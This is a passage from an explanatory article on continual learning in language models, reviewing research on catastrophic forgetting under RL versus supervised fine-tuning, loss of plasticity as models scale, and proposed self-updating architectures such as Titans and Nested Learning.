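For one job, deferring it might be enough. The amount of material from one job doesn't grow with the model. Even 100 million tokens, Patel's upper estimate for six months' experience, would give a 100-billion-weight model only one token for every thousand weights. In the same study, a model with 410 million weights forgot a lot (1.27 nats) after training on 400 million tokens of code, about one token per weight. A large model could learn a job with little forgetting if only that ratio mattered, but the learning rate matters too, and a model that has to learn a lot from a few corrections may need large updates.

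### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

The main result in *RL's Razor* was that RL caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers written by a person or another model, whereas RL uses the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model both ways on mathematics, chemistry and software tool use. With RL, the model improved on these tasks while its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed, but with supervised fine-tuning it reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing earlier abilities.

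They explained the difference with a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2 or 8. At first, the network spread its answers over all the even labels. Supervised training that labelled every even digit 0 removed this spread, although the task didn't require it. RL rewarded any even label, so it could leave the spread mostly unchanged.

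The size of such a change has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer *y* the probability π₀(y), and the new model gives it π(y), then:

KL = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the result is zero if nothing has changed. Measured on the new task alone, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's original behavior, supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model, which it tends to do by default.

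Several later studies found the same advantage. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another with RL and saw little forgetting, but forgetting returned when supervised fine-tuning replaced RL. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept supervised training but used the model's own answers for replay. In the hardest case it tested, the average performance drop on earlier tasks shrank from 13.9 points to 0.7. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of the model's internal structure, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

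The strongest challenge came in November 2026, when Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that supervised fine-tuning looks bad because researchers choose the settings that do best on the new task. In one experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples lowered the score on the new task by 1 point but reduced the loss on earlier abilities by 9 points. They then compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a copy that has seen the correct answer guides it token by token. They chose the settings for both methods based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities.

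| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Use of tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods perform about equally well on chemistry and tools, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam. It also worked over a wider range of settings, which would matter for a system that updates itself without an engineer to tune it. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried dozens of settings, so careless tuning may not fully explain their result. Joshi and colleagues repeated their analysis with 14 billion weights and found the same pattern, including catastrophic forgetting under the wrong settings. Better training helped a great deal in these studies, and it was still needed when the model was twice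 as large.

### Networks that stop learning

A system that learned on the job for years could also become worse at learning new tasks, even if it forgot nothing. Dohare (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, turned the ImageNet picture collection into a long series of tasks, each a choice between two kinds of picture. The network got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a linear network, which cannot learn complex features. *Nature* published a later version in 2024, with Sutton among the authors.

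The problem appeared in many kinds of network and with many standard training methods. A remedy called continual backpropagation resets a small fraction of the least-used units after each example, so the network always has some newly reset units. This seemed to preserve the network's ability to learn indefinitely.

These were image networks, but Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found the same problem in transformers trained on ordinary text, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. At first most models learned Vietnamese faster after more cycles, and the larger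 ones benefited more, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly.

Larger models held out longer. With *P* weights, the decline began after about this many blocks of five billion tokens:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. By this formula, a model with one billion weights would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

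Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot prevent loss of plasticity. They are probably right about a system that never stops training, but the problem matters less for the next few years. By the same formula, a 100-billion-weight model would begin to decline after about 80 trillion tokens, over five times as many as DeepSeek's base model was trained on. This estimate extrapolates to a model 300 times larger than any they tested, so it could be far off. The decline they measured was also small, and they didn't find its cause. It appeared even when they mixed the languages together from the start, so sudden changes of task don't fully explain it.

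Early training can also interfere with later learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image networks on pictures with random labels, then on pictures with the real ones. The narrowest networks never fully recovered, while the widest ended up almost as accurate as if they had seen the real labels from the start. In language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, however, training first on code, mathematics, German or Finnish led to worse English at every size. Harwani and Zheng had increased the training data along with the model size, so the larger models had no more spare capacity than the smaller ones. The comparison overstates the harm, because the models that started with English saw more than twice as much of it.

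### Models that update themselves

Several proposed designs would let weights change during use. According to Transformer, Google Research's Titans, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a frozen model. The module updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens. In November 2025 Google published Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly to take in new information and others change slowly to protect what the model has already learned. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

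HOPE's versions had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, too narrow a range to show whether its advantage grows with scale. The benchmarks also didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably makes a model "forget a little bit less". He thinks a real solution would have to collect its own training data and work out for itself what problem it is trying to solve. Karpathy is more hopeful and thinks a solution is three to five big papers away.

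Some commercial products already update model weights using customers' data. Google's Vertex AI service lets customers train adapters, each about the size of a short phone video, for its Gemini models, but the customer has to set up the training. Social media feeds come closer to learning from use because they adjust to each user in real time, but they only select what to show next. Patel's complaint in late 2026 that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor suggests that no product he had tried could learn a job through use.

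### What progress through scale would look like

Larger versions of GPT-3 gained more from the examples in their prompts than smaller versions did. A similar experiment on continual learning would train several sizes of one model on the same six months of corrections from a single job. If each larger model improved more from those corrections, kept its earlier abilities, and continued to do both over the next six months, continual learning would appear to be improving with scale, as few-shot learning was in 2020.

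If replay, RL or gentler updates produced most of the improvement at every model size, the closer precedent would be reasoning, where much of the progress came from new training methods that scale made possible. The forgetting studies look more like this so far. Loss of plasticity fits neither case well, because larger models still lose plasticity, only later.

These studies also leave out half of the question, which is whether larger models gain more from each example. They mainly measure what a model loses when it trains on plenty of new material, such as the 100,000 examples that Luo and colleagues used.
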